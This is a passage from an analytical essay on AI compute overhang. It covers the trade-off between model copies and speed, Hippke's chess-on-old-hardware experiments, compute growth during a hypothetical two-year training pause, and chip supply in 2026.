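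A company might prefer fewer, faster copies. Under Steinhardt's rule, it can exchange k³ copies for one that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, the 180,000 copies become 1,440, each writing 1,250 tokens a second, and total output falls to a fifth. (Steinhardt's own example divides the number of copies by 5 here, but the rule requires dividing by 125.) The rule underestimates the loss of output near the top speed. In the NVIDIA study of Llama 3 70B, making a copy 50 times as fast cut total output by a factor of 390, whereas the rule predicts a factor of seven.

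Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought AIs in a computing overhang might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. With today's chips, it is much easier to run many AIs at once than to run them that fast.

### Modern chess software on old computers

If software is what holds AI back, a better program should do well even on old hardware. Hippke (2020) tested this with chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke asked how old an ordinary computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program.

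Hippke simulated older computers by limiting how many future positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could search, since a slower machine searches fewer positions in the same time. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and either slower versions of itself or older programs, then worked out which year's computers would have run at each speed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at the speed of an Intel 486 from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke estimated that, at the widest gap, modern software needed two to three orders of magnitude less hardware than programs of the time, equal to a little over ten years of progress in computers.

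In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeated the experiment with speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on old processors. The table gives some of the results. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 64%.

| Positions searched per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
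| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Hippke concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a home computer from 1997, while the programs of the time reached it only around 2006. The dates could be wrong by a few years. By Hippke's own measurements, a Pentium from 1995 could search about 140,000 positions per move in a game with 15 minutes for 40 moves, which is enough to exceed that rating.

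The table also shows that good software can make up for only so much missing hardware. Cutting the search to a sixteenth costs Stockfish about 100 points at the top of the table and 900 at the bottom. Hippke expected later programs to have the same problem and guessed that the gap would stay below three orders of magnitude.

Chess may be an unusually favourable case for running new software on old hardware. Stockfish 8 needs little memory and uses ordinary processor instructions. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old Pentium, and a larger network might not fit on such a machine. Hippke warned that if human-level AI depends on a new kind of chip, older chips won't add to the overhang.

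The experiment also measured only the hardware needed to run the program. Stockfish's developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games against itself on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 who had only a 486 couldn't have done that. The hardware to run a much better chess program therefore existed years before the hardware used to develop it. The difference is greater still for language models, because training one takes much more computation than running it.

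Software for language models is also improving much faster than chess software did. If its efficiency rises tenfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a gap of two to three orders of magnitude would open in two or three years.

### A two-year pause

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years but still let companies install chips. Installed AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, companies will have about 11 times as much computing power when the ban ends as when it began, compared with about twice as much if growth slows to 1.4-fold a year.

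Growth would fall to 1.4-fold immediately only if companies bought far fewer chips. The world is now adding computing power so quickly that even level spending would greatly expand the total for the first few years. The table assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and that companies keep all their old chips in use.

| Spending on chips during the pause | Computing power after two years |
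|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 11 times |
| Stays level | 4.4 times |
| Falls at once by about 70% | 2 times |

Sceptics of the overhang argument reply that the pause would cut spending. Companies buy AI chips largely because they expect better models, and a ban would remove much of that reason. But a drop of 70% seems unlikely if companies could still sell access to existing models and customers kept finding new uses for them. Spending could fall by more if the ban also covered new products, or if investors expected it to last.

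Even an 11-fold jump would leave training compute below where it would have been without a pause, because the largest runs have been growing fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. The worry is that the growth would come in a single step, with less time to notice problems along the way. Software could add a bigger step than chips. If researchers kept working on small models during the two-year ban and efficiency still rose tenfold a year, the first large run afterward would benefit from a 100-fold gain.

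Some estimates of the jump in computing power after a pause are too high. In a comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reader supposed that NVIDIA would release three generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. But NVIDIA has released new generations about every two years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a billion dollars would buy 2.8 times as much after three years.

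*Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether progress after a pause would catch up with the old trend or only resume at the old rate from a lower level. There has been no long pause in AI to study. Heninger looked for comparable overhangs in other technologies and found none, but this is only weak evidence against one in AI, since few industries have had to stop while their main input kept getting cheaper so quickly. Some catching up seems likely because the chips would be there, although companies might first have to install faster links between chips that had been serving customers before using them for a large training run.

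*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people who cite an overhang don't say whether they mean that a pause would do net harm or only that it would help less than it seems to. The calculation above supports the weaker claim. After two years of waiting and a period of fast growth, the most capable AI would still probably arrive later than without a pause. To show net harm, someone would have to argue that the harm from faster growth outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

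### Do slower chips mean a smaller overhang?

Slower progress in chips makes the overhang smaller. Suppose the software for human-level AI comes ten years after the hardware is good enough. If the price of computing halves every two years, the money that would have bought enough computing for one copy will buy enough for 32. If the price halves every five years, it will buy enough for only four. Slower progress also reduces the overhang that builds up during a pause in AI development. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a way to avoid a sudden takeoff, but doubted that anyone would want to.

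The number of copies that a training cluster can run, however, does not depend directly on how good its chips are, because chip quality is not a factor in 3 × D / T. With chips half as fast, a company would need twice as many to train the same model in the same time, and those chips could then run just as many copies. Slow hardware progress would reduce the number of copies only if it made companies train on less data or for longer.

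A limit on training can even increase the number of copies. Near the latency wall, where a training run of fixed length can't get any larger, a company with more chips than the run could use could run copies on the rest. No company is near that point yet. All the AI chips shipped since 2022, equivalent to 21 million H100s, could together do only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a day at their peak rate, which is too little to reach the wall even for a one-day run.

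Training runs start to lose efficiency before they reach the wall, so that loss matters sooner. On H100s, it starts at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a one-day run, and a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips could do more than five times that in a day. Even with Rubin's better links, a company that retrained its model every day would gain little from adding sites to each run, and would probably use them to run copies of the model and experiments instead. Limits on moving data would then reduce the overhang for training and increase it for running AI.

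A new algorithm could also suddenly make existing chips more useful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with "physical headroom", the computing power that data centres can supply divided by the amount that human-level AI would need when the software is first ready. At a headroom of 8, there are more than enough chips when the software is ready, but at 0.75 there are too few to run it. In the second case, an algorithm that did the same work with a tenth of the computation would raise the headroom to 7.5 without any new chips.

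How much capacity an algorithm could free up depends on the bottleneck it removes. If waiting for memory makes generating a token take three to ten times as much hardware time as reading one, eliminating the wait would let the same hardware run at most three to ten times as many copies of the model. An algorithm that needs less arithmetic is not bound by that limit. A change to the code that runs a finished model can reach every data centre within days, but a new kind of model has to be trained first.

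Greenblatt and Mallen cite the reasoning models of 2024 as a recent example of a large algorithmic advance. Companies built those models on existing chips, but the models used more computation per answer, which soon increased demand for chips. An algorithm that frees computing capacity may create new uses for it just as quickly.

### Has heavy use in 2026 used up the overhang?

Heavy use has absorbed most of the spare capacity that the AI boom began with, but it hasn't removed the ability to run huge numbers of copies of an AI. Newman (2026) reports in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to AI designs. By May 2026, demand was so strong that rents for four-year-old H100s were rising after years of decline. Newman cites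 a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory chip output in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

The share of chip production that could still be switched to AI has also shrunk. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips made up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so switching the rest to AI could have raised AI chip output almost sevenfold. If high-performance computing's share of production is close to its present 68% share of TSMC's revenue, switching everything else would now raise output by only about half.

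Reports from the past few months disagree about whether chips are still scarce. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In September, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that production of NVIDIA's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand the following year. But in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026) reported in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic had handed back some rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs by nearly 30%. Parekh expects American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to free up more chips.

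Unsold servers are literally an overhang, though probably a small one so far. If rental prices for chips fall by 30%, a company can rent about 1.4 times as many for the same money.

But chips already in use can also count as part of an overhang. AI Impacts' definition covers any hardware that people could divert to a powerful new system, and a data centre answering customers' questions can load a different model within hours. If a human-level model were as small as Llama 3 70B, the equivalent of 21 million H100s could run about 40 million copies on long tasks. A human-level model may well be much larger, which would lower the number, but the chips to run millions of copies are already in place.

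A single company's computing power could also grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and that others still hold much of the world's total. The two companies could keep growing faster than the total for a few more years by buying, renting or partnering to get a larger share of it. After that, their growth would depend on how many chips the industry could make.

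Money limits a sudden scale-up too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion. A site with a thousand times the computing power would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors couldn't be sure of a return. A company with a convincing breakthrough might raise enough for a tenfold increase, but it would still have to wait for many of the chips.
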